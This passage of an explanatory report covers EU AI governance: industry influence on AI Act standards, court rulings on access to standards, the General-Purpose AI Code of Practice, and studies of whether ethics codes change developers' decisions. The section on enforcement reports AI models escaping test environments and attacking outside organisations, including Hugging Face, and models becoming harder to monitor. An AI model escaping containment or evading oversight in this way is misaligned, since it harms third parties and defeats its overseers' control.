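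Both sides could be right, because the majority depends on how consultants are classified. Companies and consultancies account for 78 of the 143 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's count. If seven of the consultants had called themselves independent, the total would have fallen to 71, just under half. A self-employed consultant is independent of any employer but may still have Microsoft as a client. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent.

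### How the committee decides

The number of seats is only a rough guide to influence. Experts in the working groups try to draft by consensus, which in standardisation means nobody maintains a serious objection. At this stage they represent themselves or their employers, not their countries. A multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch, pay the fees and seek a place in each delegation. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who expressed similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen experts from one company, but different countries, defend each other's comments.

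Companies also gain influence by submitting text they have already written. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, explained that drafting often starts with no draft and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the discussion, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. The emergency measures of October 2025 may have strengthened this advantage, since they gave six delayed drafts to small groups of experts who were already active. Some members raised concerns, according to ETUC, and the chair drew up a plan to address them.

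After the experts agree on a draft, national standards bodies vote on it and can reject it, even if the experts were unanimous. Larger countries' votes count for more, and each body forms its position through its own national committee. In October 2025, the working group unanimously agreed on the text of the quality management standard, but the draft then failed to win enough support from the national bodies. A company with people in many national committees can try to influence this stage too, but it has to persuade the other members of each committee.

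The European Commission has seven officials in JTC 21 who observe and advise but can't vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Four European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers also take part without a vote. The Commission gives them grants for all their standards work, not just AI. These grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, the trade union confederation.

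Some of these groups hold important positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. These positions give civil society some voice, but it has to spread a few people over dozens of documents, while a large company can assign an expert to each document that affects its products.

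### Two rulings on standards as law

The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide what it means for private bodies to write texts with legal effects. The first case began with a youth centre in Dublin, whose floors and walls cracked because the stone beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the stone's supplier under a contract that referred to the Irish version of a European standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard.

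In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could. A private organisation had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published the reference that gave it legal effects. A harmonised standard therefore forms part of EU law. If a French court is unsure how to interpret "effective oversight" in an AI standard, it can ask the Court of Justice. The Court also held that following the standard did not decide whether the stone was good enough under Irish sales law. By the same reasoning, the recruitment firm couldn't defeat a discrimination claim just by showing that its tool met an AI Act standard.

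The second case began when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal. It held that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

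The ruling means the Commission must release a harmonised standard on request, though it did not abolish copyright in standards or oblige CEN and CENELEC to stop selling them. The Official Journal published the reference to EN 18286 in October, so a union should be able to ask the Commission for a copy instead of buying one. The human oversight draft has no reference yet, so the same right doesn't apply, even though comments can influence a draft more easily than a finished text.

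Access remained disputed after the ruling. In December 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC brought a case in the EU's General Court against the Commission's release of standards that include their work. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court took no position in the 2024 judgment on minutes, agendas or lists of participants.

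### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted exactly those documents. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. In July, before receiving an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but can't force them to change a decision. The Commission answered the document request in August, stating that it did not hold the documents. Its reply to the complaint followed on 12 February 2026:

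| Corporate Europe Observatory's demand | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | The Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert |
| Make consultants declare their interests and clients | The rules for the Commission's own expert groups don't suit standardisation |
| Publish minutes and working documents | They are not part of EU law, and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially |
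| Represent society's interests in a more balanced way | The Commission already funds civil society groups, and the work needs industry's expertise |

The two sides also disagreed about who is responsible for the process. In January 2025 the Commission had written of CEN and CENELEC that it was "not responsible for the content they produce", or for how they produced it. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found this difficult to reconcile with the case law when she opened the inquiry *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She said the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, including a duty to monitor the work in detail, but maintained that it had no power over technical content that complies with the law.

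Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) put this request first, in its headline.

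### Should the drafters be anonymous?

Corporate Europe Observatory's best argument is that the public gets access to the final text of a standard after the important choices have been made. Anyone can look up which members of the European Parliament proposed an amendment to the AI Act, but not which expert proposed a definition of acceptable risk in a standard, or whom that expert works for. A reader who knew that a passage came from a company selling hiring software might look harder at what it leaves out.

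The best argument for the Commission's position is that standards should be written by people who know how the systems work. Experts in the Commission's own advisory groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If that rule applied to the people who write standards, it would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, and the resulting standard might be impartial but impossible to test. There are also checks on what the experts write. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, the Commission can refuse to publish a reference to the standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that its review is more than a formality.

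However, this is only an argument against excluding industry experts. A Microsoft engineer could declare their employer, and a consultant their client, without giving up a seat. The Commission has also cited data protection, but CEN and CENELEC could publish how many experts each company sends without naming any of them. The case for keeping minutes private is stronger, because experts may speak less freely if a competitor or customer can read what they said.

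The Commission may be able to ask for this without a new law. Its standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small businesses and civil society. A future request could also require them to report and publish how many experts come from each company and consultancy. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and could refuse such a request, but the Commission might then write common specifications itself.

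## How can a voluntary text gain legal force?

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the AI Act gives them a legal effect that protects companies that follow them. Other voluntary texts can gain force in a similar way if a law, treaty or contract attaches consequences to them. The main example in EU AI law is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

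### How independent experts wrote the Code

Article 55 of the Act adds duties for providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single calculations. Providers must assess and mitigate the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article doesn't specify how to assess a risk or how many days count as undue delay.

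The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code to fill in such details. Thirteen of them wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), and the final text on 10 July 2025. Outsiders could therefore see who was in charge and how the text changed, which is harder with JTC 21's standards.

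| Chapter | Who it is for | What signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | Document the model on a standard form |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |

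The drafters also had to decide which systemic risks to prioritise. Some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal concern for fundamental rights, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). The Code recognises risks to rights in general terms, but it lists only four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a popular chatbot gave women worse career advice than it gave men, the harm could be widespread without fitting any of the four.

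### Who signed, and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed at all (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing from the list.

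When xAI announced its decision in July 2025, it called the copyright chapter an overreach and said that other parts would harm innovation. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He was partly right, since the Code adds details that Article 55 doesn't mention, such as which executives should monitor risk. But any specification adds detail to the text it interprets, and a company that dislikes the additions can comply with the Act in another way.

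### What a signature is worth

For companies that follow the Code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on checking their adherence to it. It also promised to treat early signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement every measure. Under Article 101 of the Act, it must take commitments in a code of practice into account when setting a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way of showing compliance on that subject, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

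A provider that signs the Code can offer its adherence as evidence of compliance, but the Commission may decide that the evidence isn't enough. The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that Article 55(2) lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, whereas the presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) applies only to harmonised standards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* is therefore wrong to state that signing the Code brings that presumption.

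Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under the Act and must show by other adequate means that they meet them. The European Commission expects these companies to report their measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a *gap analysis* that compares the measures with the Code. The companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

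The Code thus affects companies that rejected it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of alternative approaches. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, can choose its own safety measures but may have to explain how they compare with those in the Code.

The Act as adopted in 2024 included a stronger option. Article 56(6), in the version reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. For general-purpose models, the Commission and the member states' AI Board instead confirmed that the Code was adequate and left it voluntary. The Commission has taken a similar approach to labelling AI-generated content, and it says more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on this.

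### How Commitment 8 specifies accountability

The OECD and UNESCO principles both include accountability, but neither text specifies who inside a company should answer for a dangerous model. Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter largely addresses this by requiring signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk, give the people responsible appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

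Measure 8.1 divides the responsibilities into four types. The middle column below summarizes the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the last column gives invented examples.

| Responsibility | Arrangement that satisfies the Code | Arrangement that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or suitable independent body oversees risk management | The board leaves the subject to the chief executive |
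| Ownership | Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates | A policy team with no say over research manages the risks |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't run research or products monitors risk management | The head of research is the only monitor |
| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The board relies on the research team's own account |

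Under the Code, a signatory that meets all four conditions, as appropriate for its models' risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. This presumption applies only to that measure and doesn't establish that the signatory has complied with Article 55. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to a single board member.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, specifies the commitment further. It interprets the commitment from its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then recommends priorities for providers and turns Measure 8.1 into a detailed checklist.

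The more specific these texts are, the less legal force they have. Article 55 is binding but general, Commitment 8 is more specific but voluntary, and the checklist is advice on how to follow the commitment. The Commission can't fine a provider just for leaving a checklist box empty. It would have to show that the provider breached the Act, and the empty box could be part of the evidence.

An inspector could check much of Measure 8.1 from an organisation chart and a few job descriptions. Resources are harder to judge, because the Code requires them to be "appropriate" without setting a number. A risk executive could claim to have enough staff with three people or with 300. Measure 8.1 doesn't give the risk executive the power to stop a release.

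Concrete signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who reports systemic risks to the authorities. These are examples, so a signatory can choose others. Companies can also borrow wording from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft that the nonprofit evaluator wrote for a hypothetical developer. A template reduces the work of compliance, but it also makes it easier for a company to produce the right document without changing its practices.

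### The first enforcement steps

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, about three weeks after it received them. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Companies must answer formal requests. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply.

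Two safety incidents soon became the main subject. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

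By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

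On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore used its power to request information but has not yet decided whether either company broke the law.

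### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model can fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it to the public. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

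Recital 97 partly supports the wider reading. It exempts a provider's own model from the duties when the model is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that breaks into an outside platform could affect the rights of that platform's users. However, a recital can't override an exclusion in the articles, so the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

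The Code is clearer on this point. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. They must send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has reported "without undue delay".

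OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. A promise in the Code can't extend the Act to cover them. If the Court decided that the Act doesn't cover a particular test, the Commission couldn't fine a signatory just for breaking a promise about that test.

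### Can the Commission check what providers declare?

Civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Like the draft standard on risk management, the Code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, provided it describes and justifies them.

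In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) sees the same problem in how companies test models. Deciding what counts as conclusive evidence, or when to stop testing, is partly a value judgement, but providers need not disclose it as one. She proposes a public classification of these choices to make them visible without dictating what companies choose. GovAI's findings on biological risk support part of her case. Providers' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much.

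The Code contains some protection against a misleading declaration. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it, and must include any available reports from independent evaluators. If they used no independent evaluator, they must justify that choice. The Office can also evaluate a model itself, and employees can use its confidential channel to report violations.

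These checks depend on staff. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 people, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to Soares. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter backed a call for 100 people in that team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have only 76 people. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would improve access but require still more specialists.

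The drafters had also assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. If the Commission doesn't adjust the threshold, the Office may have to rely even more on what companies declare.

### Copying a definition into law

A legislature can also make a voluntary text binding by copying it into law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly through a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods. Parliament and the Council replaced this with wording close to the OECD's definition of an AI system. Recital 12 says the definition should align with the work of international organisations, to give companies legal certainty and make agreement between countries easier.

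Copying the words into the Act gave them legal consequences. A company that wrongly decides its software isn't AI faces little consequence under the OECD Principles, but under the Act, the same mistake could lead the recruitment firm to sell a high-risk system without a conformity assessment and expose it to a fine. The Court of Justice also has the final say on what the words mean in EU law, even though the OECD wrote most of them.

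A small change in wording can also have legal consequences. The OECD observes in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy. EU legislators put "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" into the definition itself, so a lawyer can argue that software with no autonomy falls outside the Act. If the OECD revises its definition again, the Act will stay the same until the legislators amend it.

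This route worked because the OECD had already drafted a usable description of a technology, and such a description is more exact than a principle. Other bodies can reuse a detailed voluntary code in the same way. The UK government intended its AI cyber security code to inform a global standard, and in April 2025 the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification based on it.

### Putting principles into a treaty

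The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. The Convention uses nearly the same definition of AI as the OECD. Its principles are also familiar, including human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy.

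A signature shows an intention to join, but the Convention binds only parties that ratify or otherwise accept it. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have done so. From then on, a party that ignored the principles would be breaking international law, unlike a country that ignores the OECD or UNESCO texts.

The effect on companies is much less direct. The Convention applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks, but can choose between applying the Convention's obligations and taking other appropriate measures. The recruitment firm could therefore face different rules in two countries that had ratified it. The parties review implementation together, but the Convention creates no fines and no court of its own, so a rejected applicant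 would still need to rely on national or EU law.

### Writing principles into contracts

A buyer can make a principle binding by writing it into a contract, without new legislation. Amsterdam developed standard clauses for buying algorithms, which became the basis for EU model clauses on public purchases of AI. A city buying the recruitment firm's tool could require quarterly figures on selection rates for men and women. If either rate fell below four-fifths of the other, the contract could give the firm 30 days to explain or correct the gap, and allow the city to end the contract if the firm did neither.

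Such a clause supplies what the principle of fairness lacks, including someone who must comply, a test and a sanction. Public buyers also have some freedom to ask for more than the law does, so the city could demand these figures before the Act's high-risk rules apply. But under EU procurement law, the conditions must relate to what the city is buying. The city can demand tests of the hiring tool, but it cannot require the firm to adopt a general policy on social responsibility. A supplier's endorsement of the UNESCO principles would therefore be a poor substitute for a clause about the product.

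The main weakness of a contract is that it usually gives rights only to the parties who made it. If the firm conceals a poor result, the city can sue, but a rejected applicant generally can't enforce the clause. The city may also decide not to sue because it prefers to keep a tool that saves its staff time. A large software company may refuse to negotiate its terms with a small employer.

### Punishing false public promises

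Consumer law can apply to promises that a company makes to the public. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats breaking a code of conduct as misleading if the trader has advertised that the code binds it and the breach is likely to affect a consumer's decision. The commitment must also be one that "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". Falsely claiming to have signed a code is always prohibited.

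This test separates most value statements from enforceable promises. "We believe in responsible AI" is aspirational, while "We delete your recordings within 30 days" is a firm commitment that an investigator can check. A consumer authority could act on the second statement even if no AI law required the company to delete anything.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took a similar approach in 2021 when it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The agency alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them indefinitely, and that it had misled users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The order thus affected the product itself, although the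 company's original promise had been voluntary.

The recruitment firm sells to employers, so consumer law gives its customers little help. They would have to rely on their contracts or on the rules against misleading advertising to businesses. For companies that do sell to consumers, the law makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer may advise publishing only the vague one.

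## Do value statements change what engineers and product teams decide?

A vague public promise could still do some good if it changed what a company's staff build. After reading "AI should be fair", an engineer at the recruitment firm might compare the CV-sorting tool's results for men and women before anyone asked. Most researchers have studied whether this happens by asking staff about their work. Experiments are rare, and the most direct one dates from 2018.

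### The ACM code experiment

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the ACM, a computing association that can expel members who break it. They recruited 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

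All participants then read 11 *vignettes*, or short dilemmas. For each one, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seven vignettes came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four came from an earlier study of business students. The topics included user data, code quality and honesty towards customers.

The code had no statistically significant effect on students' or professionals' responses to any vignette. The result stayed the same when the researchers dropped two students who had barely looked at the code. The table shows the share of each group that chose the action in three of the vignettes.

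| Action | Students, code | Students, control | Professionals, code | Professionals, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Take data home on a personal drive | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| First option in another intellectual property dilemma | 45% | 47% | 71% | 50% |

The 21-point gap among professionals in the last row was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 11 vignettes and two kinds of participant, one gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and the students showed almost none.

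### What the experiment could have missed

With so few participants, the code could have had a fairly large effect without the researchers detecting it. If a vignette splits professionals evenly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 49 + 0.25 / 56) ≈ 0.19,

or 19 percentage points. The true difference would have to be about 27 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding it, and more after the correction. For the test-evading software, the data fit anything from the code lowering the share of professionals who would write it by 13 points to raising it by 24. The headline of the university's press release, NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), is therefore too strong. The researchers found no evidence of an effect, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.

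The control group is a bigger problem for judging value statements. Its members had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line value statement and can't show how people would behave at a company that had neither.

The choices were also hypothetical, and participants saw the code only once. In a real job, an engineer could cite the code to a manager who wanted the cheating software, which a questionnaire doesn't capture. The engineer might also fear for their job and write the software anyway. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

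### The students who remembered Dieselgate

The vignette about evading a test resembled Dieselgate, the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to emit less pollution during inspections. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the scandal, though the researchers had not named it. None of them had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting a decision to a scandal may influence developers more than a code of ethics does.

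This is a small finding, and the researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal. Students who follow the news may be more careful in general, and those who refused to write the software may have been more eager to say why. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the comparison can't be made for professionals, the group that matters most.

### What research on AI teams has added

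No direct replication of the experiment seems to have followed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia, and few concerned generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, one of the companies whose tools the studies discuss.

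The review does suggest that value statements can make staff more aware of AI ethics. Until about 2022, many developers told researchers that fairness or explainability had nothing to do with their work. Later studies found much more awareness. Australian practitioners often traced theirs to their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles, while Europeans more often mentioned the GDPR. The 26 practitioners Vaast interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

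Awareness has had less effect on priorities. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Both findings can be true because an engineer can know that the hiring tool needs a bias test but have no time to run one.

### What staff need before they can act

Before a value statement can change a decision, someone must notice that there is one to make. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. More than half of the 421 developers in a 2024 survey for researchers in Oslo said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

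An engineer's authority to act on an ethical concern depends on how much of the business the concern threatens. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviews with 21 of them. One engineer reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes, and the company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake. Another, who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself but saw no way to raise the concern, because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company. The participants volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

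**Time and metrics** mostly favour launching products over ethics work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of them in AI ethics work. Their colleagues were usually friendly, but product teams prioritised launches and were rewarded for results they could count, which made it hard to get credit for preventing harm. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people. Deng and colleagues describe a partial remedy at some companies, which kept people working on good documentation by making it part of their performance targets.

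People who speak up bear the career risk. In Widder and colleagues' study, insecure finances and immigration status limited what engineers felt able to do. An engineer whose visa depends on the job has more to lose by objecting. Ali and colleagues found that raising problems was especially risky for staff from marginalised backgrounds, who may be the first to notice that a product treats people like them badly.

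A manager's backing is the factor with the strongest quantitative evidence. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles about generative AI. The managers mostly saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set higher up, although engineers often assume that product managers decide whether an ethical problem stops a launch. Some managers also assumed that another team had already checked the product. A concern can therefore pass from engineer to manager to director without anyone deciding on it.

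In the survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge, and 37% named a lack of incentives. About 80% had taken at least one responsible AI measure, but the cheaper measures were more common:

| Measure | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 47% |
| Ethics or responsible AI training | 43% |
| Testing for bias | 30% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25% |
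| Adversarial testing (trying to make the system misbehave) | 14% |

### Do principles help if managers support them?

Smith and colleagues also examined how these measures related to conditions at the respondents' workplaces, controlling for industry and company size. Leadership commitment, principles and formal policies were each associated with all eight measures. The results are *odds ratios*. If a share p of people take a measure, the odds are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio is the odds with a condition divided by the odds without it.

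| Workplace condition | Range of odds ratios |
|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 to 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 to 7.06 |
| Generative AI policy | 2.20 to 14.44 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest odds ratio, 14.44, as "up to fourteen times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 4% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing, odds 14.44 times higher would raise the share to about 38%, roughly nine times as many. The overstatement is proportionally greater for common measures. With a starting share of 30%, an odds ratio of 4 would raise the share to 63%, or about twice as many.

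These figures support value statements more than the ACM experiment does, but they don't establish that principles have any effect. A company that cares about bias is likely both to publish principles and to pay for bias tests. Participants reported both the conditions and their own conduct, and someone who believes their employer is responsible may describe both favorably. Google funded the study, and most participants worked in the United States.

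Principles had their highest ratio for ethics training, while policies, which tell staff what to do, had theirs for adversarial testing. Sending people on a course is easier than running a test that might delay a launch. Clear incentives were associated with bias tests and audits but not significantly with protecting privacy, which one manager can do alone. In the interviews, managers said that principles helped them justify ethical work only when the principles were backed by leaders or resources. The results largely fit the 2019 argument by Mittelstadt, one of the seven researchers, that principles alone can't guarantee ethical AI.

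### Checklists and impact assessments

Checklists and impact assessments are more specific than principles. A form can include questions about which groups the recruitment firm's tool might harm and who will test for that harm. Deng and colleagues report that staff in early studies seldom used such forms. By 2024, however, Madaio and colleagues found data scientists and product managers adapting fairness checklists to their own projects.

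Staff can also fill in a form without thinking about it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed one technology organisation for about 22 hours in 2023. Its governance team supplied templates, training and personal coaching, yet data scientists largely ignored the templates. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another said she would use the templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. One team completed them after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

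The researchers then tried to make the form more engaging. They asked 29 practitioners to look for possible harms in their own projects, using questions from Microsoft's impact assessment. Everyone did the first task without help. Before the second, some read ordinary AI-written stories about harm, while others read more surprising and severe stories that a more elaborate system had tailored to their project. In one story, maintenance software neglects a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it.

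| | Ordinary stories | Tailored stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, no story | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms found in first task | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms found in second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The tailored stories made people spend longer and think more broadly. The stories may also help explain the Dieselgate result, since a scandal may influence people only when they recognise their own project in it. In the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed, staff had heard about biased AI so often that they dismissed the familiar cases as irrelevant to their work.

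However, the experiment measured attention, and listing more harms doesn't make a product safer. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. Six of the nine had read tailored stories and described changes such as stricter data checks. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

Neither study compared a checklist with a statement of principles, so the case for checklists rests mainly on reasoning. A checklist names tasks, so a manager can see whether someone has done them, but it doesn't ensure that they were done well. Balayn and colleagues, whose 2023 study is in the review, found practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them and then used the results to defend their model.

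A form probably works better when someone other than the person completing it needs the answers. One product manager described a tool that records where each dataset came from and under what terms. Its approval number goes into the product's record, where security and compliance staff can check it. This matters for Article 27 of the AI Act, which will require certain deployers to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they use a high-risk system. More organisations will complete the assessment because it is compulsory, but they could still write it after choosing the system.

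### When the value statement trains a model

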